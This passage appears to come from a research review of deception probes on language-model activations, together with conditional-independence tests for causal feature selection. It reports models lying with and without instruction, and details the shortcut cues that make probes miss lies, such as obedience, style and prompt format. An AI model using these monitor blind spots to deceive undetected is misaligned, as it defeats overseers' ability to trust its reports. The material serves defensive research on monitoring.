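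If each answer is kept with the prompt that produced it, every false answer follows a character's prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the character. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. They built three more datasets, in each of which the truth conflicts with one suspected cue. The first made the false answer likelier by giving the model earlier examples in which a scoring rule rewards false answers. The second reversed the link between truth and a character's belief by describing someone who privately believes a falsehood and may or may not voice it. The third made compliance favour the false answer by asking for an answer in square brackets and putting only the false answer in brackets.

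The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false answers as more honest than true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues adapted the probe in the first row to make the one in the second, and developed a new probe, shown in the last row.

| Training contrast | Own prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
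|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
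| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and deceptive DolusChat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4. One probe might score that low by accident, since an irrelevant direction need not score exactly 0.5 on a given dataset, but eight are unlikely to. These eight seem to treat obedience to an instruction as a sign of honesty. Because the dataset sets obedience directly against the truth, their low scores are evidence that they rely on this cue, and not only that they fail under unfamiliar conditions. The remaining probe scored 0.956, but it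 also ranked answers backwards on two other tests, so it may have the same pattern in reverse.

"Obedience" may be too narrow a name for the cue, because the obedient answer is probably also the one to which the model assigns a higher likelihood. But likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because two of the probes that failed on compliance had perfect scores when only likelihood was reversed.

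It is less clear how much this explains about role-play. In role-play, a true answer also goes against the character's prompt, yet the DolusChat probe scored 0.901 on role-play and 0.032 on compliance. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three reversed-cue tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on answers that shared a character's prompt. Some cue that the researchers haven't identified is presumably responsible.

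To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues started from true and false statements in chat format and added yes/no questions with a system prompt that orders a wrong answer. The training data contain both the obedient false answer and the disobedient true one, so obedience no longer predicts the label. Compared with the chat-format probe trained without these questions, the AUC rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test and from 0.885 to 0.976 on the role-play test with a shared character's prompt. The new probe's training data also had one extra topic (the symbols of chemical elements), so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but it comes close to an experiment on the cause of the shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect compliance score is expected, because they designed the training data to remove that cue. The role-play test is harder, and the new probe scored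 at least 0.900 on it for all three language models.

The new probe detects statements that the ordinary assistant would consider false, whatever the reason for making them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, were interested in a different property, the intention to mislead. They took two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, one on facts that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on characters with a motive to lie. They ran both on texts that sound deceptive or contain falsehoods but are not meant to fool anyone.

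Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcastic remarks, counterfactual statements, answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and lines that the model recited as an actor in rehearsal. They flagged fewer than 36% of the texts in which the model spoke as an alien visiting Earth, or paraphrased or translated someone else's deceptive line. The probe trained on characters flagged 96% of the answers from a "medieval peasant", while the probe trained on instructed facts flagged 4%. The texts were the same, so the difference must come from how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probes.

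Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes react to role-play, to factual errors or to the topic of deception, but their design doesn't separate these explanations. The recited and translated lines both express lies, and the very different results suggest that false content alone doesn't trigger the probes. But in their examples the paraphrases and translations come with remarks from the assistant, and the researchers averaged scores over the whole reply, which would dilute the effect of the lie. Their sample answer from the alien is also correct (it names Russia as the largest country). And the stress tests contain no real lies in the same formats, so a format that raised every score would cause the same false alarms. The results are good evidence that neither probe detects an intention to mislead, but they don't show which cue each one uses.

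### Changes of style and subject

Kumar trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under system prompts that asked for honest or deliberately false answers, and the probes used activations from the last token of each answer. The probes' AUCs on ordinary test data were 0.998 or higher. Kumar then had the models give 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles, including pirate, poetic and sarcastic. The mean AUC fell to 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for the 4-billion, 0.609 for the 12-billion and 0.485 for the 27-billion.

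Kumar thinks the system prompts cause small differences in style between honest and false answers, and that the probe learns these differences. A larger model adopts the pirate's voice more faithfully, which overwrites more of them. To test whether better training data would help, Kumar added examples in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic), retrained the probes for the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models, and tested them on the other four styles. The table shows the results for the 27-billion-parameter model.

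| Training data | Layer | Mean AUC on the four held-out styles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Ordinary answers plus four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement Kumar reports, from chance to near-perfect detection, occurs without any added styles. Kumar re-selected the layer for the retraining experiment, and the original recipe scores 0.921 at the new layer. The added styles account for the remaining 0.06, about as much as they added for the 4-billion-parameter model (from 0.916 to 0.979). They helped most with sarcasm, where the AUC on the larger model rose from 0.793 to 0.932. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data. The advice to vary the style of training data still looks sound, but the choice of layer seems to matter much more. A developer who tested only on ordinary answers would have had no reason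 to prefer layer 34, because both layers score almost perfectly on them.

None of this shows that the probe relied on style. Honest and deceptive answers changed style together, so style and label never conflicted in the test, and the drop shows only that the probe fails under distribution shift. Kumar also found that a classifier using only word frequencies in the answers had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.56. Honest and false answers therefore hardly differed in vocabulary, which counts against the style explanation. Kumar then considered whether the probes detect uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions, measured as entropy. This is unlikely, because correcting for entropy lowered the AUC by at most 0.004.

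The best evidence of a shortcut in Kumar's study comes from examples labelled deceptive in which the model may have given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. These made up 29% to 41% of the examples with that label. When Kumar scored them separately, the AUC was 0.999 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.998 for the 27-billion-parameter model. For examples with actual false answers, it was 0.998 and 1.000. The probe performs about equally well whether or not the model lied, which suggests that it detects the instruction. Kumar points out that it might instead detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. The retrained probe may likewise just be better at recognising the instruction in any style.

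Changing the kind of deception had a larger effect. Kumar's probe for the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on examples from MASK, a benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe. A probe trained and tested on MASK had an AUC of 1.00.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They trained probes on MASK and tested them on DolusChat, with the threshold set to catch 90% of lies. On Qwen models, the probes flagged more than 30% of truthful replies. The probes transferred better on Llama models. Changing who wrote the text also caused false positives. A probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on other models' replies, flagged more than half of that model's own truthful replies at strict thresholds.

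### Lies without an instruction

A deployed model that deceives its user will usually do so without an instruction to deceive. Some of the deceptive replies that Hollinsworth and colleagues generated are of this kind. In their test sets, 271 of 2,979 deceptive replies from the 8-billion Llama and 122 of 2,928 from the 70-billion Llama were unprompted. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the unprompted share at 27% to 29%, which doesn't match these counts.)

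The overall AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 say little about so small a group. If a probe ranked every prompted lie correctly and every unprompted one at random, its AUC for the larger model would still be

$$1-\frac12\cdot\frac{122}{2928}\approx 0.98 .$$

To look at the groups separately, the researchers calculated a paired AUC, which is the share of scenarios in which the deceptive reply scores higher than the truthful reply to the same question. A probe can't improve this figure by recognising scenarios that tempt a model to lie, because both replies come from the same scenario. For prompted lies the paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00. For unprompted lies it was much lower:

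| Language model | Probe trained on the model's own replies | Probe trained on the original DolusChat replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

At the threshold the researchers used in practice, the probes flagged 9% of unprompted lies by the smaller model and 2% of those by the larger one.

A model told to deceive may produce a short, flat denial, and a probe could learn to use denials as a cue for deception. The experiment doesn't manipulate that cue, however, so it shows only that the probe fails under distribution shift. The unprompted lies also differ from the prompted ones in how much they conceal. Many work by omission or euphemism, and some reveal the damaging fact. In one scenario, an audit found that explosives had passed through a checkpoint undetected, and a religious leader asks whether his donation shipments are safe. Both the "truthful"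 and the "deceptive" reply tell him about the explosives, and the probe gives both a score of 0.09, which is hard to call a mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard the result as strong evidence that the probe is broken. A fairer comparison would match prompted and unprompted lies for how much they conceal.

### Whether deception is a single state

A probe can also fail because "deception" covers several different things and the probe's training data contain only one of them. Researchers clearly use the label in different ways, since they classify the same kinds of text differently.

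| Text | Contains a falsehood | Meant to mislead | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character states a false belief | yes | no | lie for von Klinski and colleagues, honest for Gupta and colleagues |
| A correct answer despite an instruction to lie | no | perhaps | deceptive for Kumar |
| A reply that omits a damaging fact | not necessarily | yes | deceptive for Hollinsworth and colleagues |

This matters for the probe trained on characters with a motive to lie, because two studies judged much the same behavior in opposite ways. Von Klinski and colleagues retrained the probe and counted it as a success (an AUC of 0.941) when it scored most false statements by characters as more deceptive than the assistant's true ones. The original probe flagged 96% of the medieval peasant's answers, which Gupta and colleagues considered a failure.

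A probe can fail without relying on a shortcut, and omission is the clearest case. A reply that leaves out a data breach may consist entirely of true sentences, so a probe designed to detect false statements would be right to score it as honest.

However, different labels don't imply different states inside the model. If prompted and unprompted lies involved unrelated states, a probe trained on one kind should be nearly useless on the other. Luikham tested this on Llama-3.1-70B, using scenarios that contained either an instruction or an incentive to deceive. The directions that separated lies from honest answers in the two settings had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, where identical directions would have a cosine of 1 and chance would give about 0.011. A probe trained on prompted lies detected unprompted ones with an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe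 trained on unprompted lies. A probe trained on unprompted lies detected prompted ones with an AUC of 0.999.

These results rule out two unrelated states for prompted and unprompted lies, at least in this model. They fit a shared component plus a cue that only the prompted examples contain. A probe trained on prompted lies would put weight on that cue, which is missing from unprompted lies, whereas a probe trained on unprompted lies would never have learned it. But prompted lies may also be easier to detect, in which case almost any reasonable probe would do well on them. Luikham offers a similar explanation, and also suggests that the noisier labels of the unprompted examples may have made the probe trained on them less dependent on its setting.

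Luikham's unprompted lies were much easier to detect than those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, probably because they were blunter. Luikham's scenarios state a fact and the user then asks about it. Another possible reason is that the AUC isn't paired, so some scenarios could reveal the label by tempting the model more strongly. But the probe would then probably have scored higher than 0.604 at the last prompt token, when the model has already read the whole scenario.

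The evidence for separate states is better for types of lie. Luikham also trained a probe on prompted examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. It correctly identified only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of unprompted omissions, while guessing would give 33%. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also finds that agents that lie without an instruction use a narrower range of methods, with less omission and coercion. But the instructed agents also had a deceptive role and worked examples in their prompts, which could account for the extra variety.

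One of Kumar's geometric arguments for several states is that the activations' largest principal component, the direction in which they vary most, separates honest from deceptive examples with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This doesn't show that deception needs several directions, because the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that best separates two classes. Kumar's full linear probe is a single direction, and it scores 0.998 or more. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence, but shortcuts specific to each dataset would also produce it. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to balance the instruction against the truth within each type of deception, as von Klinski and colleagues did for false statements, and then check whether the probes still failed to transfer.

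*AgentDecept* trains a separate probe for each of three types of deception by tool-using agents: falsification, concealment and equivocation. Separate probes make sense if the three types correspond to different internal states, but they can still learn shortcuts. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so another language model wrote additional dialogues from 12 templates, in deceptive and honest versions. If deception is much more common in the synthetic dialogues than in the real ones, a probe can improve its accuracy by recognising synthetic text.

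## How conditional-independence tests work and fail

Von Klinski and colleagues identified the cues their probes relied on by building data in which each cue conflicted with the truth. Developers who can't rebuild their data can instead use a conditional-independence test, which tries to determine from a sample whether a cue still carries information about the label once certain other variables are known. Most algorithms for causal feature selection run many of these tests in sequence.

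### A test step by step

In the earlier example of a prompt-injection detector, a request for an action outside the user's task makes a text both malicious and longer. Let $X$ be the length of the text, $Z$ the strength of such a request, and $Y$ the annotators' rating of how malicious the text is. If the example graph is right, length tells us nothing more about the rating once the request is known. The test takes this as its null hypothesis:

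$$H_0:\; X \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid Z.$$

The next step is to compute a statistic, a number that tends to be small if the null hypothesis is true. For continuous data the usual choice is the partial correlation, which is the correlation left between $X$ and $Y$ after subtracting from each the part that a straight-line function of $Z$ predicts. It depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

$$\rho_{XY\cdot Z}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}.$$

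Suppose the correlation is 0.50 between length and rating, 0.80 between length and request, and 0.50 between rating and request. The numerator is $0.50-0.80\times0.50=0.10$ and the denominator is about 0.52, so the partial correlation between length and rating given request is about 0.19.

Fisher's z test converts this into a quantity with a known distribution. With $n$ texts and $k$ conditioning variables (here $k=1$), it computes

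$$T=\sqrt{n-k-3}\;\cdot\;\frac12\left|\ln\frac{1+\rho_{XY\cdot Z}}{1-\rho_{XY\cdot Z}}\right|.$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the variables are jointly Gaussian, $T$ behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a $T$ at least as large as the observed one. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a level $\alpha$ fixed in advance. For $\alpha=0.05$, that happens when $T$ exceeds 1.96.

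With 200 texts, $T$ is about 2.73 and the p-value about 0.006, so the researcher concludes that length and rating are dependent given the request. With 50 texts and the same correlations, $T$ is about 1.32 and the p-value about 0.19, so the test misses the dependence. If the correlation between length and rating were 0.40 instead of 0.50, the numerator would be $0.40-0.80\times0.50=0$, and the request would fully account for the correlation.

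### Why failure to reject is not proof of independence

A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a type II error is failing to reject it when it is false. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. If the true partial correlation is 0.19, the power is about 78% with 200 texts but only 26% with 50, so a test on 50 texts would miss the dependence about three times out of four.

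With 50 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with no dependence and also with a much stronger dependence than estimated. To argue that a cue is nearly irrelevant, the researcher would have to name the largest partial correlation small enough to ignore and collect enough data to exclude anything larger. If that limit is 0.05, this takes more than 1,500 texts even when the estimate is exactly zero. Selection algorithms usually skip this step and treat every non-rejection as independence.

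More data won't always strengthen a weak test statistic. *Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (2026) lists causes other than too little data, including opposite effects that cancel out, dependence confined to extreme values, and a change in a distribution's shape that leaves its average almost unchanged.

Effects can also cancel in the world, not just in the statistic. Suppose $X$ raises $Y$ directly and lowers it by exactly the same amount through a third variable. $X$ and $Y$ are then independent even though $X$ causes $Y$. A perfect test would correctly detect the independence, and an algorithm that relied on it would discard a cause of $Y$. Causal methods exclude this case by assuming faithfulness, which means that the only independences in the data are those the causal graph implies.

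### Tests for other kinds of data

Fisher's z test is fast and widely used. In their survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) found it in all seven software libraries they examined. But it tests for zero partial correlation, which guarantees conditional independence only under restrictive assumptions, such as a joint Gaussian distribution. The main alternatives make different assumptions.

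**Contingency tables** suit variables with a few categories. Researchers divide the data into groups with the same value of $Z$ and compare the count $n_{xyz}$ in each cell with the count $m_{xyz}$ expected under independence:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{x,y,z}\frac{(n_{xyz}-m_{xyz})^2}{m_{xyz}},\qquad m_{xyz}=\frac{n_{x\cdot z}\,n_{\cdot yz}}{n_{\cdot\cdot z}},$$

where a dot means a total over that variable. In the detector example, formatting and label were independent overall but not among texts with attack-style wording. With 400 texts in the proportions given there, the counts are:

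| Wording | Formatting | Attacks | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-style | absent | 80 | 10 |
| Attack-style | present | 90 | 60 |
| Other | absent | 20 | 90 |
| Other | present | 10 | 40 |

Each combination of formatting and label contains 100 texts, so $\chi^2$ is zero when the test doesn't condition on wording. When it does, $\chi^2$ is 22.8, far above the cutoff of 5.99, so the test detects formatting as a spouse of the label. Nearly all of the 22.8 comes from the texts with attack-style wording.

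This method needs enough texts in each cell. Ten yes-or-no conditioning variables would create 1,024 groups, more than twice the number of texts. Researchers can bin continuous variables to use the method, but Averin and colleagues note in their survey that this changes the null hypothesis to independence between the binned versions.

**Regression tests** fit one model that predicts $Y$ from $Z$ and another that also uses $X$, then check whether $X$ improves the fit. For a yes-or-no safety label, both models are usually logistic regressions. Regression tests generally examine only the average of $Y$, but for a yes-or-no label the average determines the whole distribution. They can still fail if the model has the wrong form, for instance because it leaves out an interaction.

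**Residual tests** predict $X$ from $Z$ and $Y$ from $Z$ separately and look for a relation between the prediction errors. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proposed a version that works with any regression method. If $R_i$ is the product of the two errors for text $i$, the statistic is

$$T_{\mathrm{GCM}}=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)},$$

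which is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis if the regressions are good enough. Roughly, the product of their mean squared errors in estimating the true averages has to shrink faster than $1/n$.

This statistic measures only the covariance of the errors. Shah and Peters give an example in which $X=Z\cdot N_X$ and $Y=Z\cdot N_Y$, where $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are unrelated noise. Given $Z$, $X$ and $Y$ are independent, but their errors tend to be large at the same time because $Z$ scales both. A test for any dependence between the errors would therefore wrongly reject conditional independence. The covariance test avoids this mistake, but it misses cases where $X$ changes the spread of $Y$ without changing its average.

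**Kernel tests** look for many more forms of dependence. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, show that $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ exactly when

$$E\Big[w(Z)\,\big(f(X)-E[f(X)\mid Z]\big)\big(g(Y)-E[g(Y)\mid Z]\big)\Big]=0$$

for all functions $f$, $g$ and $w$ with finite variance. Shah and Peters's test checks one choice, in which $f$ and $g$ leave their inputs unchanged and $w$ equals 1. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) covers a very large family of smooth functions at once. Its cost grows with the cube of the sample size, so doubling the data makes it about eight times slower. It also has a reputation for finding dependence too often.

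**Conditional mutual information** measures how much knowing $X$ tells us about $Y$ when $Z$ is already known:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=E\left[\log\frac{p(X,Y\mid Z)}{p(X\mid Z)\,p(Y\mid Z)}\right].$$

The conditional mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ given $Z$ is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y are independent given $Z$. Researchers often estimate it by counting how many other data points lie near each point. The null distribution of the estimate has no simple formula, so they approximate it by shuffling the values of $X$ among points with similar $Z$ and recomputing the estimate many times. The method assumes little about the shape of the data, but it is slow and needs large samples.

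**Conditional randomisation** generates artificial copies of $X$ from its distribution given $Z$, without looking at $Y$. If the statistic from the real $X$ is larger than nearly all of those from the copies, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. With $B$ copies, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{copies with a statistic at least as large}\}}{B+1}.$$

The false-rejection rate is guaranteed if the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is known, whatever the distribution of $Y$. A developer who adds formatting to texts at random before annotation knows this distribution exactly and could test whether the annotators respond to the formatting. The distribution is unknown for text collected elsewhere, and *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing* (2022) notes that researchers usually estimate it from the same data and then treat it as known. *DIET*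 adds that the method requires fitting a large number of predictive models.

Averin and colleagues' survey rates six families of tests, with the residual tests under "machine learning" and no separate rating for conditional randomisation:

| Family | Distributional assumptions | Sample needed | With many conditioning variables | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | strong | small to medium | weak | very fast |
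| Contingency table | categories only | moderate to large | weak | fast to moderate |
| Regression | weak to moderate | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Kernel | very weak | moderate to large | moderate | moderate to slow |
| Nearest neighbour | very weak | large | weak | slow |
| Machine learning | very weak | large | moderate, with limited evidence | slow |

*Fast Nonparametric Conditional Independence Testing via Two-Stage Regression* (Strobl, 2026) introduces BLITZ, a flexible test designed to take well under a second. BLITZ removes broad, smooth effects of $Z$ with a simple polynomial regression and computes a few nonlinear functions of the residuals. It then uses shallow decision trees to remove the remaining effects of $Z$ from those functions, and tests the covariance of the results. In Strobl's simulations, its false-rejection rate was closer to the intended level than those of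 other fast tests.

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *GFCM*, propose a competing test. They agree that BLITZ is well calibrated but criticise it for converting categories to numbers, because renaming the categories can then change the result. In addition to the usual covariance, their test uses the size of the prediction errors and their position in the distribution, so it can detect changes in spread and in extreme values. They report that every fast competitor loses power as the number of conditioning variables grows. These comparisons come from the developers of a rival method and mostly use simulated data.

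### No test works for every continuous distribution

Shah and Peters proved that a general-purpose test is impossible when $Z$ is continuous. Suppose a test falsely rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ for every distribution that has a density and in which $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent. Then for every distribution $Q$ that has a density and in which they are dependent, and for every sample size,

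$$P_Q(\text{reject})\le\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, such a test would detect even the strongest dependence at most 5% of the time, no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

He and colleagues give an example that shows why. $X$ is the thirtieth decimal digit of $Z$ plus some noise, and $Y$ is the same digit plus separate noise. Given the exact value of $Z$, $X$ and $Y$ are independent. But nobody would think to look at the thirtieth digit, so $Z$ appears irrelevant while $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of about 0.89. A test that detects real dependence in data that look like this will also reject here, where the null hypothesis is true. Shah and Peters show that every test has this kind of problem for any dependent distribution.

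The theorem means that a test's guarantee always comes from an assumption about the data, for example that the relation between $X$ and $Y$ changes only gradually as $Z$ changes. The theorem doesn't apply if researchers know the distribution of $X$ given $Z$. It also doesn't apply if $Z$ has only a few values, because researchers can then run an ordinary independence test on the examples that share each value. For monitors, whether the theorem applies depends on what the researcher conditions on. To test whether an activation is independent of the source dataset given a harmful-or-harmless label, the researcher conditions on a variable with two values, so valid tests with power exist. To test whether the label is independent of the source dataset given the activations, the researcher conditions on continuous variables, so the theorem applies. Methods that look for invariant feature sets use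 this second kind of test.

Many tests have a weaker guarantee. For each distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, the false-rejection rate eventually falls to $\alpha$ or below, but there may be no sample size that is large enough for all such distributions. Sutherland (2026), *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, shows that these tests can have power against many kinds of dependence, but each has almost none against some. Sutherland also reports an error in the argument that KCI's developers gave in 2011 for the test's consistency. One of the developers has acknowledged the error.

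The digit example is contrived, and He and colleagues don't think it explains why tests so often fail on ordinary data. They trace KCI's false rejections to errors in the regressions on $Z$. Some of the effect of $Z$ stays in the residuals of both $X$ and $Y$ and shows up in the test as a direct relation. They also show that a better kernel for $Z$ increases power but tends to cause more false rejections. For a developer, poorly fitting regressions are therefore a bigger concern than hidden digits.

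### High-dimensional inputs

These regressions are hard on safety data because the inputs have many dimensions. Fomin's experiments represent each text with 4,096 activations from the chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B, or with 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, argue that conditional-independence tests are unreliable for finding shortcuts in high-dimensional data. They cite earlier work in which nonparametric tests lost power as the dimension increased.

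Zheng and Makar use the example of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The developers also have other labels for each photograph, such as the type of camera and the patient's sex, and want to know which of these affect the image. Zheng and Makar train a model $s$ on half the data to predict these labels from the image $X$. On the other half, they use KCI to test whether the short summary $s(X)$, rather than the image itself, is independent of each label $V_i$ given the disease and the other labels.

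Prompts can be summarized in a similar way. Fomin's classifier for naming a text's source dataset compresses thousands of activations into one score per dataset, but this summary may omit something. Zheng and Makar's proof requires a model that could predict each relevant label perfectly, though they relax this for yes-or-no labels. If the trained model is poor, a real shortcut can look like independence. Zheng and Makar also say, based on KCI's consistency, that the procedure finds the right labels as the amount of data grows without limit. Given Sutherland's results, that guarantee needs further assumptions.

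A large conditioning set lowers a test's power even if $X$ and $Y$ are single numbers. In Fisher's z test, each conditioning variable reduces the effective sample size by one. With 50 texts and a partial correlation of 0.19, conditioning on 20 variables instead of one lowers the power from 26% to 17%. The loss is usually greater for flexible tests, because they have to estimate the effect of all the variables together.

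Near-duplicate features also cause problems, and activations are likely to contain many of them. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.50 with the label and 0.95 with each other. The partial correlation of either one with the label, given the other, is only 0.09. With 200 texts, $T$ is 1.30 in both cases, so an algorithm that tests each feature given the other could discard both, although either would be a useful predictor on its own. Detecting this partial correlation with 80% power would take about 900 texts.

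Summarizing features can introduce the same error. In *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection*, Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2020) compress each high-dimensional feature with a neural network before estimating conditional mutual information. They note that a network trained to predict the label from two identical features can ignore one of them. The ignored feature then appears to carry no information about the label. To prevent this, they randomly remove whole features during training, so the network has to learn a useful summary of each.

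### Many tests

A researcher who tested 131,072 irrelevant features at the 5% level would expect about 6,550 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. For this many features, $T$ would have to exceed about 5.1. With 200 texts, the power to detect a partial correlation of 0.19 would then drop from 78% to about 1%. Even Zheng and Makar's cutoff of 0.001, which they chose because they run several tests, would reduce the power to 29% in Fisher's z test.

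A less strict approach is to limit the expected share of false discoveries among all rejections. The best-known procedure for this, Benjamini–Hochberg, was designed for independent tests, but tests that share variables and data aren't independent. *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) studies how the outcomes of these tests affect one another. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows for such dependence, and Averin and colleagues consider it better suited to this purpose in their survey.

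No correction helps if the p-values themselves are wrong. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey, 2026) describes this happening in small samples, where approximations break down, and in large samples when the model of the data is wrong. In a simulation in the *GFCM* paper, the averages depended on the sine of a sum of three conditioning variables, but the regression treated each variable's effect separately. As the sample grew, the false-rejection rate rose from 10% to 99%, because a larger sample makes a small, systematic error in the regression statistically significant.

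Repeated testing can also produce false claims of independence. Some algorithms test a variable with many different conditioning sets and drop its link to the label as soon as one test fails to reject independence. If each test has 78% power and the test outcomes are independent of each other, a real link survives ten tests only 8% of the time. The outcomes are usually correlated, so real links should be lost less often than this. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) still identifies this "repeated testing problem" as a source of spurious independence claims and missing links.

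### Noisy labels and measurements

Random errors in the label mostly hide dependence. In the example with length, suppose careless rating shrinks every correlation with $Y$ by a fifth, which is also the effect of randomly flipping 10% of the labels when the label is yes-or-no and balanced. The partial correlation falls from 0.19 to 0.15, and the power with 200 texts falls from 78% to 54%. Errors that have nothing to do with the text can't create dependence.

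Systematic labeling errors can lead a developer to keep a shortcut. If annotators tend to rate long texts as more malicious, length is related to the recorded label even after accounting for the request. A test that finds this relationship is right about the recorded label, but a developer who takes that label for the truth will mistakenly keep length as a feature. Collecting more labels from the same annotators won't help.

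Errors in the conditioning variable are at least as dangerous. In the detector example, a developer has to estimate $Z$. Return to the case where length and rating have a correlation of 0.40 and $Z$ explains all of it. If random errors in the estimate shrink its correlations with length and rating by a fifth, to 0.64 and 0.40, the partial correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.40-0.64\times0.40}{\sqrt{(1-0.64^2)(1-0.40^2)}}\approx0.20.$$

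With 200 texts, $T$ is 2.90, and the researcher wrongly concludes that length matters beyond the request. With 2,000 texts, $T$ would be 9.3. Dividing $Z$ into coarse bins has a similar effect because the differences within each bin remain uncontrolled. Robinson and Lall (2026) warn in *PAIR-CI* that the standard practice of imputing missing data before testing often leads tests to reject true null hypotheses.

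## Choosing features with independence tests

Causal feature selection usually aims to find the label's Markov blanket. In principle, this takes one test per input, since an input belongs to the blanket if it still depends on the label given all the other inputs. *Model-Augmented Estimation of Conditional Mutual Information for Feature Selection* (2019) rejects this approach because tests with so many conditioning variables are unreliable. Selection algorithms therefore condition on fewer variables and rely on assumptions about how the causal graph relates to the data.

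### What the algorithms assume

The **causal Markov condition** is the rule introduced with causal graphs, that a variable's parents make it independent of everything not downstream of it. For the prompt-injection detector, where $A$ is a request outside the user's task, $K$ attack-style wording, $F$ dataset formatting and $L$ length, the joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable:

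$$P(A,F,Y,L,K)=P(A)\,P(F)\,P(Y\mid A)\,P(L\mid A)\,P(K\mid Y,F).$$

This allows an algorithm to drop length once it has $A$. The way developers collect texts can break the condition. Suppose a dataset contains only texts that users reported, and users report a text if it is an attack or if it is tediously long. A short text in this dataset is almost certainly an attack. Length predicts the label even given $A$, so the algorithm keeps length, although the relation doesn't exist among unreported texts.

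**Faithfulness**, the converse, fails when effects cancel exactly, and also under some ordinary-looking rules. Suppose a text asks an agent either to send an e-mail or to delete a file, the user wanted one of the two, and the text is an attack if the two actions differ. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing only the requested action or only the wanted one leaves the probability of an attack at one half, though together they determine the label. An algorithm that starts by examining inputs one at a time will find neither.

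Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, show that small samples cause similar failures even when faithfulness holds. In one example, the label is usually 1 if exactly one of three yes-or-no inputs is 1. Each input is informative on its own, because changing it from 0 to 1 lowers the chance that the label is 1 from 50% to 30%. A standard search still recovered only 28% of the Markov blanket from 100 examples, but all of it from 1,000. Their algorithm, which looks for dependence given up to two additional variables, recovered the whole blanket from 100 examples, but it has to try many more combinations of variables.

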